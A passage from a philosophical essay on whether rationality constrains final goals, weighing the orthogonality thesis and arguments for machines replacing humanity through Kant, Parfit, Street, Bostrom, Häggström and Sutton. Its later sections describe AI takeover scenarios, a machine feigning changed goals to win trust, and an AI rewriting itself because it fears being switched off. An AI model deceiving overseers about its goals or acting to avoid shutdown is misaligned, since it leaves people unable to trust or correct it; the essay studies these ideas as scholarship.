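The conditions do rule out some preferences, such as circular ones. If Marta preferred the machine future to the shared one, the shared one to the human one, and the human one to the machine one, a dealer could charge her a small fee for each swap until she was back where she started, with less money.

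They can also catch conflicts between a person's goals. Suppose Marta wants humanity to end and wants her young son to live a full life. These goals need not conflict, because he could die of old age long before the last human does. But suppose the machines will take over within ten years or never, and a takeover would kill everyone. If Marta prefers every future without people to every future with them, she prefers the takeover. If she also prefers every future in which her son lives a full life to every future in which he doesn't, she prefers no takeover. No consistent ranking can contain both preferences, so she has to revise at least one.

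The axioms don't settle which one. She could give up on extinction, accept her son's death as part of it, or want humanity to end only if he lives out his life first. Each of these can fit into a consistent ranking, and she can still want whatever she ranks lower. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that it can even be appropriate to leave inconsistent desires unresolved.

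The American philosopher Sharon Street suggests a way to settle some conflicts between a person's judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates it with Street's example of a woman who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, and also to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. Her judgement about her health should take priority, because many of her other judgements support it and depend on it. By this test, most parents who were drawn to extinction should give up the idea. Marta might not have to, if she had built her career, her friendships and her sense of purpose around the machines.

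The test doesn't help when neither judgement is deeper. A diner may judge both that she ought to choose the soup over the salad and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. Street holds that judgements that conflict this directly aren't genuine, and that only genuine judgements give reasons. The paper's objection is that the diner would then have no reason to choose either, although both are good lunches.

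### Whether valuing anything commits us to valuing humanity

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary philosopher who defends a version of his view, argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If Korsgaard is right, Marta's goal conflicts with something Marta has to accept in order to have any goals.

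Korsgaard begins with our ability to step back from our desires. An animal that wants to eat simply eats, but a person can ask whether her hunger is a good reason to eat now. She needs some answer before she can act on it. Ridge sets out what follows in seven steps:

1. Someone who chooses rationally is right to judge that what she chooses is good.
2. The best explanation of why it is good is that she rationally chose it.
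3. So it is good simply because she chose it.
4. Anything good is either something that someone rationally chose or the power of rational choice itself.
5. So the goodness of everything else depends on rational choice, while rational choice doesn't depend on anything further.
6. If the goodness of everything else depends on something in this way, that thing must be unconditionally good.
7. So the power of rational choice is unconditionally good.

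Philosophers call this the *regress argument* because it traces the value of each thing back to a condition until it reaches something with no further condition. *Valuing Our Humanity* (Korsgaard 2021) explains that the "humanity" in Kant's principle is this power, our capacity to determine our ends through rational choice.

Ridge thinks the argument fails at step 2. Its defenders say that if things were good before anyone chose them, there would have to be strange moral facts, and we could not explain how we know about them. But quasi-realists hold that moral statements express attitudes and don't describe such facts. A quasi-realist can say that clean water is good whether or not anyone chooses it. She is expressing her support for clean water regardless of what people want, which doesn't require any strange facts.

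Others reject step 6. They argue that the condition of all value need not be valuable itself, just as every fire depends on oxygen but oxygen isn't on fire. Korsgaard no longer relies on the general principle that a condition of value must be valuable. She now argues that to value a person is to treat what matters to that person as important. You treat your own interests as worth pursuing only because they are yours, so you already value yourself.

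Another problem is that the argument as a whole starts from the claim that nothing is valuable unless someone rationally values it, but concludes that something is valuable unconditionally. Ridge compares this to arguing that everything has a cause, so there must be a first cause that has none. Korsgaard has replied that humanity also gets its value from being valued. Ridge suggests that she may think this value can still be unconditional, because no rational agent can fail to value humanity. He suspects that the value is then still conditional, but on a condition that is always met.

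A further difficulty with that reply is that people can be committed to valuing something that has no value. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* discusses objections by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton to basing value on commitment, and proposes a modified argument to avoid them. Guyer objects that if we have to value humanity to be agents, we can still ask why we should care about being agents. Any good answer seems to need something that is valuable to begin with.

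It is also doubtful that the argument is Kant's. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, reads the passage Korsgaard relies on as a survey of candidates for an objective end, not a regress. The argument could be sound even if Kant never made it.

Even if Marta has to value her own power of choice, she could still ask why she should value anyone else's. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't show that she should, since my interests might give reasons only to me and yours only to you. She argues instead that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. When a victim asks his tormentor how he would like it if someone did this to him, the tormentor can't hear the question as mere noise. He realises that in the victim's place he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop, and so, Korsgaard argues, he has to recognise that he has one now. This describes well how the question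 affects most people, but someone who doubts that reasons are shared will say that the tormentor can understand the question perfectly and still have no reason of his own to stop.

Even if the whole argument works, it protects the human species less than it might seem to. A machine that could reflect on its desires and choose its ends would have "humanity" in Kant's sense. So the argument is a strong objection to killing people to make way for machines. It is a much weaker objection to a future in which everyone freely decides not to have children and leaves the world to rational machines, because respecting people's power of choice doesn't require wanting there always to be people.

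### Parfit's Tuesdays and Street's Caligula

Derek Parfit thought that some aims are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other aims. His example was a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man has no false beliefs and doesn't think Tuesdays are special. He knows that the pain will be just as bad then as on any other day, and that he will mind it when it comes. Parfit argued that we have a reason to avoid an experience because of how much it hurts, and that the day of the week makes no difference to that reason.

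If Parfit is right about the Tuesday man, then reason can criticise final goals, and Marta's might be irrational too, though showing this takes a further argument. The man seems irrational because he draws an arbitrary line through his own suffering. Marta's line between humans and machines may also be arbitrary, if she would care about a life in silicon but not about exactly the same life in flesh. But someone who wants humans to survive *only* because they are human may be drawing an arbitrary line too. To criticise only Marta, a follower of Parfit has to say what about human lives gives us a reason to want them to continue.

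Parfit himself thought human extinction would be terrible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99 per cent of people, largely because of what civilisation might still achieve. Someone who thought machines could achieve it instead might accept his reason without thinking it counts against replacement.

Street defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), though it is hard to say what such a man would be like. On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight and he regrets booking the operation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that he would then be at war with himself, with his earlier selves plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. This would explain why he seems to be in such trouble without calling any single preference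 irrational. If instead he didn't mind the pain even on the day, it would be doubtful that he was in agony at all. The post objects that Street has left out a further interpretation. Parfit needs one on which the man is consistent and really suffers. Perhaps he hates every minute of the operation and still approves of having booked it for a Tuesday.

Street would say that such a man was eccentric but not mistaken. She thinks reasons exist only from the point of view of someone who values something, and that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own judgements. People can therefore have reasons they haven't noticed. Someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she doesn't realise that only a plane is fast enough.

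The standard objection to this view uses an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun and whose judgement fits perfectly with everything else he values. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to Allan Gibbard's 1999 discussion of Korsgaard. Street accepts that this Caligula would have a reason to torture people. She can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, and that the historical Caligula's values were probably not so consistent.

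Marta's case raises the same problem with less cruelty. Parfit would think it incredible that someone could have no reason to avoid causing agony just because he doesn't care about it. Street finds it harder to believe in reasons that apply to people whatever they value. An example can't settle this by itself, because Parfit and Street can agree on everything about Caligula except whether he is making a mistake.

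### Whether fully rational people would agree

The philosopher Michael Smith takes a position between Williams and Parfit in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Like Williams, he thinks a person's reasons depend on what she would want after ideal deliberation. But he also thinks all fully rational people would want the same things to be done in the same circumstances. Such people would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they would have adjusted their desires until these formed a unified whole, much as a scientist adjusts her theories and her reading of the data to fit each other. If Smith is right, either everyone would share Marta's goal after deliberating fully or she is making a mistake.

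How people argue gives some support for this. When two people disagree about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, each thinks the other is wrong. They don't usually conclude that there is a reason for one of them and none for the other. Smith takes this to show that part of our concept of a reason is the assumption that rational people would agree. That may well be right, but the assumption could still be false.

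He also points to moral progress. Argument helped bring about wide agreement that slavery is wrong, which suggests that reasoning can change what people want and might do so again. But wars, laws and economic change also helped bring it about, and everyone involved was human, with broadly similar childhoods and sympathies. It is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from argument, and harder to infer that people who began with quite different desires would have reached it.

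Requiring a person's desires to be unified doesn't ensure that rational people would share the same final goals. Reversing all of a person's preferences leaves them just as consistent, and they seem to support one another just as well. Someone who cares about machines, finds human life ugly and thinks that each attitude explains the other could have a very unified set of desires. So if fully rational people would converge, it must be because they start with something in common or because rationality requires more than consistency and unity.

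Smith accepts that fully rational people might not converge in what they want, and says that there would then be no moral reasons of the kind we suppose. If they did converge, they might all favour replacing humanity, and then the people appalled by Marta would be the ones making a mistake.

### Knowing that something is wrong and not caring

If one of these arguments convinced Marta that ending humanity would be wrong, would she want to prevent it? According to *motivational internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right or wrong necessarily has some motive to do it or avoid it. Externalists think a moral judgement motivates people only when combined with something else, such as sympathy or a desire to do what is right.

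Williams's view is also often called internalism, but it is about which reasons a person has, whereas motivational internalism is about what happens when she makes a moral judgement. Someone could accept either view without the other.

Motivational internalists claim that judging you ought to do something always comes with a motive to do it. An ordinary example shows why people find this plausible. If a friend told you she had become convinced she ought to vote for a different party, you would expect her to feel at least slightly inclined to do it. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, thinks that the capacity to be moved by the thought that you ought to do something sets human beings apart from non-rational animals. That is a weaker claim than internalism, because a person can have a capacity without using it every time.

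Externalists reply with the amoralist, an imaginary person who agrees that torture is wrong but doesn't care at all. If such a person is possible, internalism is false. Internalists usually answer that she isn't making a moral judgement, and only means that torture is what other people call wrong. This dispute is hard to settle, because she could identify wrong acts as reliably as anyone and even teach a course in ethics. Smith and others defend a weaker form of internalism, on which a moral judgement brings a motive unless the person is being irrational. This allows for someone so depressed that nothing motivates her.

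Psychopaths seem to be real examples of the amoralist. They show little remorse or concern for others, yet many can say which acts are wrong. It is less clear whether they understand what they are saying. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in secure hospitals were worse than other patients at separating moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, those with higher overall psychopathy scores were about as good as the rest at picking them out. Psychopaths are a problem for internalism if they fully understand that an act is wrong and feel nothing, but not if they understand it only in part.

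Even if internalism is true, it offers humanity limited protection. Bostrom's points about motivating beliefs also apply to Marta. Her hope could outweigh the motive that comes with a moral judgement, and she might never reach the correct judgement. If she became convinced that replacement was right, internalism implies she would have a further motive to bring it about.

### The verdicts on Marta

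| View | Has Marta made a mistake of reasoning? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | No | A false belief, or a plan that wouldn't work |
| Williams | Only if sound deliberation from what she already cares about would turn her against her goal | Learning more about what she cares about |
| The four axioms | No | A conflict with another of her preferences |
| Kant and Korsgaard | Yes, if she is willing to have people killed; less clearly, if everyone freely chose to die out | A break in the regress argument |
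| Parfit | Yes, if something about human lives gives her decisive reason to want them to continue | A good argument that machine lives would matter as much |
| Street | No, if her values are fully coherent | A more deeply held value that conflicts with her goal |
| Smith | Yes, if all fully rational people would want humanity to survive | Convergence on some other goal, or no convergence |

Motivational internalism isn't in the table because it gives no verdict on her goal.

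The disagreement concerns only final goals. If machines will never feel joy, everyone in the table can agree that Idris's support for replacement is based on a mistake.

Technical understanding of intelligence could help to correct a mistake like his. It might also help Marta to see that her plan wouldn't work, or to imagine more accurately what a world of machines would be like. But if her mistake is the one that Korsgaard or Parfit would find, she has failed to recognise the reasons for action that people's capacity for choice, or their suffering, gives her, and studying neural networks needn't reveal those reasons.

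## Arguments that high intelligence would rule some goals out

If Korsgaard or Parfit is right, Marta has failed to see a reason that applies to her, and perhaps a far more intelligent mind would see it. Several writers have argued that high intelligence rules out some final goals, either because it reveals moral truths or because of how minds learn, bargain and compete. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, so some of these arguments could succeed without refuting him. They might show, for example, that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible but extremely unlikely, which would still be good news.

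### Discovering what is right

Kant held that more rational beings have a better understanding of what is moral and a stronger motive to do it, as Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out. Applied to very intelligent machines, this idea gives the following argument:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find out which ones.
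3. A mind that knew them would act on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would not pursue a goal that the moral truth condemns.

Yudkowsky, who now defends the orthogonality thesis, believed something like this when he was young.

The first premise is moral realism. The second, that a highly intelligent agent would discover the moral truths, is a separate claim, because there could be moral truths that no amount of intelligence would reveal. The third, that the agent would act on them, is stronger than motivational internalism, the view that a moral judgement brings *some* motive, because it requires that motive to outweigh any others. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.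 Someone who was 70 per cent confident of each premise, and thought them independent, should be only about 34 per cent confident of all three.

A defender can support the second premise by comparing ethics with mathematics. A machine that could outwit humanity would have to know a great deal of mathematics, even though numbers can't be seen or touched. If it can discover abstract truths of that kind, it might discover moral ones too. The defender can also grant that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible but argue that it is unlikely, just as a superb biologist who rejects evolution is possible but unlikely.

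The comparison has a weakness. Mathematicians usually find their errors because a false claim leads to a contradiction, and scientists find theirs because a prediction fails. Marta's preferences can be consistent, and they don't predict anything, so a mind that improved by removing contradictions and failed predictions might never find a reason to change them. Some realists will answer that we grasp certain moral truths directly, such as that agony is bad, and that intelligence includes this ability. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't include it, so we would need a reason to expect this ability to improve along with planning.

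Häggström objects to the third premise. He imagines a superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go, and asks how it would respond to the claim that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments, or that it reduces the pleasure in the world, the machine can agree and carry on as before, because it cares only about Go. A realist will say that "bad" means more than this, and that a machine that understood the full meaning would be motivated by it. That may be so, but it restates the third premise.

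The argument doesn't specify how much intelligence is enough to rule out a goal. The disagreement between Hinton and Sutton therefore doesn't refute it, since both may be far below that level. For the same reason, the argument helps little in predicting what a clever person will want.

### Learning a goal that nobody can write down

The philosopher Steve Petersen tries to get to ethics without assuming that moral facts are there to be discovered. In outline, Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues as follows:

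1. Nobody can program a complex final goal in full detail, so a superintelligence would have to learn it.
2. Learning a final goal means bringing one's goals and beliefs into a coherent whole.
3. Any superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, given coherence, lead to ethical behaviour.
4. So an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows.

Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is hard to specify. The programmers would have to decide whether staples, C-clamps or clips only 20 nanometres long count, and whether an object is still a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine built to maximise paperclips becomes much less dangerous.

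It is hard to see how anyone could learn a *final* goal, though, because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that coherence can serve as the standard, because it is definite enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar when they work out what they really want. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we think his values have changed and improved.

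One of Bostrom's proposals for teaching values to a machine shows how beliefs could shape a goal. The machine considers many possible utility functions, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and picks the plan with the best average score. Suppose one candidate counts every bent piece of wire as a paperclip, and the other counts only clips that somebody could use. Converting the whole planet would produce 1,000 trillion pieces of wire and leave no one to use them, while ordinary factories would produce 10 trillion useful clips. If the machine gives the first candidate a 10 per cent chance, converting the planet scores 100 trillion on average and the factories score 10 trillion. If it then studies what its designers wanted and lowers that chance to half a per cent, the planet's score falls to 5 trillion, and the machine builds factories.

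This design needs a standard that determines which candidate is right, and Petersen admits that it is a mystery how anyone could specify one. If the standard is "whatever my designers wanted", the machine had that goal from the start and has only learned how to achieve it. He still describes the problem in *Machines learning values* (2020), where he says that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard.

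The argument depends most on its third premise. Petersen accepts that a coherent Caligula at least seems possible, so he doesn't rely on coherence alone. He starts with coherence over time, which the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays seems to lack. An agent with a settled plan has to be able to count on its future selves. But Caligula could cooperate perfectly with his future selves and go on torturing everyone else, so the argument relies heavily on the other beliefs that Petersen attributes to a superintelligence to extend that cooperation to others. The argument also doesn't cover simple goals, since a machine that calculated the decimals of pi might have very little to learn about what it wanted.

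### General intelligence and second thoughts

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They take this to be about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they take to be about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

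To repair the argument, someone would have to show that general intelligence can also go with any goal. Müller and Cannon doubt it:

1. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence.
2. Anything with general intelligence can reflect on its goals, as people do.
3. Nothing obvious would stop it from revising a bad goal and acting on the new one.
4. So we have no good reason to think that such a machine could have just any goal.

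In support of the first premise, Müller and Cannon point out that today's game-playing programs are far better than any human and threaten nobody. A chess program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by killing its opponents. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier solves the problem his orders set, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view this far would stop before realising that some things matter more than winning at Go.

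Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises of the standard argument. Each time the machine widens its view, it does so because this helps it win. Likewise, the general gives up a battle to help win the war, and she can make that decision without asking whether her side ought to win.

Müller and Cannon list four ways the orthogonality thesis might still hold, and reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström discusses the same four.

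| What might be true of superintelligent agents | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| They can't reflect on their goals | False, since by definition they can do whatever people can |
| They can reflect on them, but don't | They sometimes would, though how often may depend on their design |
| They reflect but never revise them | Nearly true, apart from special cases involving other agents |
| They revise them but don't act on the new ones | False, since a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

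Häggström's third answer, the important one, rests on the same point as Gandhi's refusal of the pill, that an agent judges a new goal by the one it already has. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a machine that wanted paperclips couldn't use some deeper measure of value, Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its final goal. He later concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind, which anyone who accepts the moral-discovery argument would deny.

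He also thinks that people change their aims so readily in part because they don't know clearly what they want, so a machine that never changes its aims might simply understand them better. His explanation fits many career changes, but it supports his argument only if machines have clear goals. A machine that acquired its goals through training might be as confused about them as we are.

Müller and Cannon rightly treat people as evidence, but one kind of mind that revises its goals shows only that general intelligence *can* do this. Their conclusion needs something closer to a rule. Dung writes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. A machine could be excellent at moral reasoning without this constraining its final goals. Some people who think carefully about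 whether humanity should continue also conclude that it needn't, so reflection doesn't always work in humanity's favour.

### Gaining by changing your goal

Häggström's special cases come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent can sometimes serve its goal by giving it up:

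1. A rational agent will change its final goal if it expects the change to serve the goal it has now.
2. A change can do this when other powerful agents can see what the agent wants and will treat it better as a result.
3. More intelligent agents are better at spotting such opportunities.
4. So among other powerful agents, an agent's final goal will depend partly on its intelligence.

Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make 100 with Alice's help but only 10 without it. It promises to pay her with resources that would otherwise become 20 paperclips. But once she has helped, paying her would leave it with 80 paperclips and cheating her would leave it with 100. Alice foresees that it would cheat, so she refuses. The machine then rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as losing 50 paperclips, and it lets her inspect the new code. Paying now scores 80 and cheating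 scores 50, so she believes the promise and helps. The machine ends up with 80 paperclips instead of 10 because it now cares about keeping promises as well as making paperclips.

Other changes would make an agent less pleasant to deal with. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100, one that couldn't bear to receive less than $80 would often get $80, although two agents like that would get nothing. A machine could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to blackmail it.

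Häggström describes a case in which an AI that wants to make paperclips gives up that goal entirely. A much stronger AI orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the paperclip maker obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker stops wanting them. Häggström adds that this might not work on an agent that follows *functional decision theory*, a newer account of rational choice designed partly to make agents immune to such threats.

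These cases refute only what Miller and colleagues call the strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in *any* environment. On their weak reading, each such pair is possible in *some* environment. (Yudkowsky draws a different distinction between strong and weak forms.) The weak reading survives because a machine far more powerful than anything around it doesn't need to impress anyone, so it can keep its goal, whatever that is.

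A machine with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes to its goals. In extreme competition among many equals who can't agree to hold back, it may have to give up nearly everything it originally cared about. One of the three illustrates this for his students with a story about a starving city. Lord Voldemort destroys the last of its food and offers to free 70 per cent of the citizens from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Anyone who wants to be chosen has to mutilate themselves a little more than their neighbours do, until nearly everyone has either accepted death or come very close to killing themselves. The machines would likewise give up their old goals to become slightly better allies or more convincing enemies, and the survivors might all end up with almost the same utility function.

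For people, a lot depends on whether the changes are real and when they happen. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a machine would serve its old goal even better if it could convince others that it had changed when it hadn't. They imagine an AI of about human intelligence that fears its programmers will switch it off, so it rewrites itself to give one-third weight each to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to. This is encouraging, but it works only if we can check the machine's code and the machine stays weak enough to need our trust until it has made the change. A machine that overtook us quickly would have no such reason to care about us.

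In the story, the AI then meets thousands of equals in space, and competition with them reduces the weight it gives to paperclips to a few per cent. The weight it gives to humanity would presumably shrink too, unless caring about humans happened to impress the other machines.

### Values that come with knowledge

Everyone so far has treated an agent's goal as something that could in principle be separated from its knowledge, at least to begin with. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects that separation:

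1. No agent in the real world can examine all its options.
2. So a capable agent needs values that tell it which few options are worth considering.
3. It acquires these values together with its knowledge, through evolution or learning.
4. So real-world intelligence cannot go with just any goal.

The first premise is clearly true. If a chess player has 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 ways for the game to go, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. In the real world, there is no limit to what might happen next. Animals cope by noticing mainly what matters to them, such as food and danger. The paper argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, cope by learning from human writing how a text would plausibly continue, and that they pick up the writers' values in the process. According to the paper, a model asked to maximise paperclip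 production would suggest materials and machinery, and the probability that it would propose using human flesh is zero.

The second premise is right that an agent needs some way to ignore most of its options, but what it can safely ignore depends on its goal. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, examines only a tiny fraction of the possible moves, and it selects them using learned estimates that have nothing to do with human welfare. A paperclip maker could similarly learn which metals and machines are relevant to its goal. It would never find the best possible plan, but it wouldn't need to, just as people have wiped out many species without comparing every possible sequence of events.

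The claim about language models is more interesting because it concerns how people actually build AI. It gives some reason to expect a model trained on human writing to start out with recognisably human values. But a probability of zero is far too confident, because human writing contains Sutton's opinions as well as Hinton's, along with a good deal of cruelty, and later training can change which of these a model acts on.

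According to the paper, natural selection makes organisms selfish because they have to compete for resources, whereas AI systems are less worrying because users select them for being useful. But machines that had to compete with each other to survive would be under the same pressure as animals, and the values that came with their intelligence might then be very bad for us. So even if intelligence and values always develop together, we would need to know how a mind developed before we could say what it would want.

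In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that minds divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values, but also doubts that all minds come to want the same thing as they grow more intelligent. She calls this middle position "oblique", like a line that is neither parallel nor at right angles to another. One of her reasons is that an agent has to describe its goal in its own concepts, which change as it learns. An AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven, an example from Miller and colleagues, has to want something else, or nothing, once it finds out that heaven doesn't exist.

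Marta could have a milder version of this problem. She wants machines to replace humans. Suppose she learns that a computer could run an exact copy of a human mind, with all its memories and affections. She can't tell from her original goal whether a world full of these copies would fulfil it or defeat it, so she has to decide. Technical understanding of intelligence could in this way change what somebody wants without revealing any moral truth. The change needn't go in any particular direction. Marta might decide that the copies are machines and welcome them, or that they are humans and want them replaced too.

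### Intelligence as its own goal

The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Taylor. In essays on his blog from 2013 onwards, he attacked the orthogonality thesis and argued that intelligence tends towards one goal in particular, which is more intelligence. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek it.
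2. In nature, every final goal began as a means to something else and outgrew its purpose.
3. Agents that use their intelligence mainly to increase it will outcompete agents that use it for anything else.
4. So the most intelligent agents will tend to pursue the growth of intelligence for its own sake.

The first premise is one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, so Land is partly using his opponents' own theory. The second has some truth in it. Animals that enjoyed sex left more descendants, and people now pursue sex even when they don't want children. If final goals arise this way, we might expect the most useful means to become one.

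The argument is weakest at the third premise. Arbital's reply to the claim that agents that love resources would win applies here too. An agent that wants intelligence only as a means may even have an advantage, since it can stop improving itself when its effort would be better spent on defence. A small disadvantage would matter only if competition lasted a long time and every inefficiency hurt an agent's chances. Miller and colleagues list the conditions for this: scarce resources, rivals with the same technology, death for anyone slightly less competitive, and no agreement to limit the contest. If one agent won early, or several made a lasting truce, other goals could survive indefinitely.

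Land does not regard the likely consequences for people as an objection, and he is right. If the sun is going to swell up and burn the Earth, that is bad for us, but it isn't evidence against astronomy. A conclusion can be dreadful for humanity and still follow from true premises, so a link between intelligence and goals may not protect us, as some people hoped it would.

### When the constraint favours replacement

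Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a way to compare these positions. We can picture a mind's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the mind revises it, and ask where the goal could settle. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If very intelligent minds all discover the moral truth and act on it, the goal could settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of such places, and then a machine's builders would have to make sure its goal started near a good one.

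If high intelligence ruled out some goals, a superintelligent mind would be easier to predict, but we would still have to know whether the future it wants includes people. Land's argument leaves only one goal, the growth of intelligence, and a mind with that goal would have no use for humans once it could grow faster without them. In the extreme competition that Miller and colleagues describe, the survivors' goals would not include humans either, unless humans were useful to them.

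Human survival might not be morally best, either. Müller and Cannon doubt that a superintelligence would have a terrible goal, but they note some arguments for thinking human extinction "ethically the best solution", for instance in an evolutionary framework, and say that a superintelligent being might accept them. They don't endorse this view, and they add that replacing humanity might not involve harming anyone. They also describe someone who accepts the view but, as a human being, is sad about it. Joan, by contrast, has never thought replacement good.

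In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Häggström discusses, Bostrom considered a more specific possibility, that morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A machine that knew this and acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into *hedonium*, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the machine would use our atoms to make hedonium. Idris, who cares about joy wherever it occurs, would then be right about what matters. Other moral theories could also favour successors whose lives would go better than ours, though many would forbid killing us to make room for them.

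If morality does require turning everything, including us, into hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), we would be safer with a machine that could ignore that requirement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and nearly all of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium. People could build a machine to respect this compromise only if a superintelligence can have goals other than the morally best one, because a machine that had to do what was best would convert our galaxy too.

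## The arguments for replacing humanity, premise by premise

People who favour replacing humanity rarely mention hedonium. Most of their arguments combine factual premises with evaluative ones. A factual premise is about what is or will be true, such as whether machines will ever feel pain. An evaluative premise is about what is good or what people ought to do, such as whether a machine's pain matters as much as a person's. If Hume is right that facts alone never imply what anyone should want, every argument for replacement needs an evaluative premise. AI researchers know more than most people about some of the factual premises, but it is much less clear that they know more about the evaluative ones.

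### Sutton's four steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked Sutton about succession. Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
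4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people who have used AI to augment themselves.

All four steps are factual claims, so someone who finds the conclusion horrifying could accept every one of them. Patel accepts them and the conclusion, but he wants to steer what happens so that it goes well for humans. He and Sutton first disagree over how to feel about succession and what to do about it.

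Sutton's technical understanding is most useful for the second and third steps. The first step is about politics, and it may show less than he needs, since countries that disagree about nearly everything have still banned biological weapons and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step fits the relationship between humans and chimpanzees very well, but it describes human politics poorly, since heads of government are seldom the cleverest people in their countries. Sutton can reply that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be more like the gap between us and chimpanzees than the gap between one person and another.

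Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to be glad about it. A farmer who learns that the river will flood her fields whatever she does has a reason to stop piling up sandbags, but not to like the flood. Sutton's four steps support the attitude of Joan, who thinks the machines will win and has stopped worrying about it. To support a more favorable attitude, he needs a premise about what is good.

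### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton offers several reasons to think positively about succession. Each has a factual part but also needs an evaluative premise, which he doesn't always state.

| Consideration | Factual part | Value it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pride | After thousands of years of trying, people are finding out what intelligence is | This success is worth celebrating even if its products take our place |
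| The view from the universe | Living things copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas machines will design other machines | A change this large is a good one |
| Humanity's record | People have run the world rather badly | A bad record makes a drastic change worth the risk |
| Entitlement | We have limited control over the distant future | Being here first gives us no right to have things our way |

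People can be proud of understanding minds without wanting to be replaced. A biologist who works out how a virus spreads can be proud of her discovery and still keep the virus in a sealed laboratory. It is also uncertain how well we understand the minds we design. Sutton contrasts children, whom we produce without knowing how their minds work, with designed intelligence, which he thinks we do understand. Patel worries about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand". Earlier in the interview, Sutton complains that large language models are too complex and uncontrolled to be a good way of doing science. His pride would better suit a kind of AI that its makers understood.

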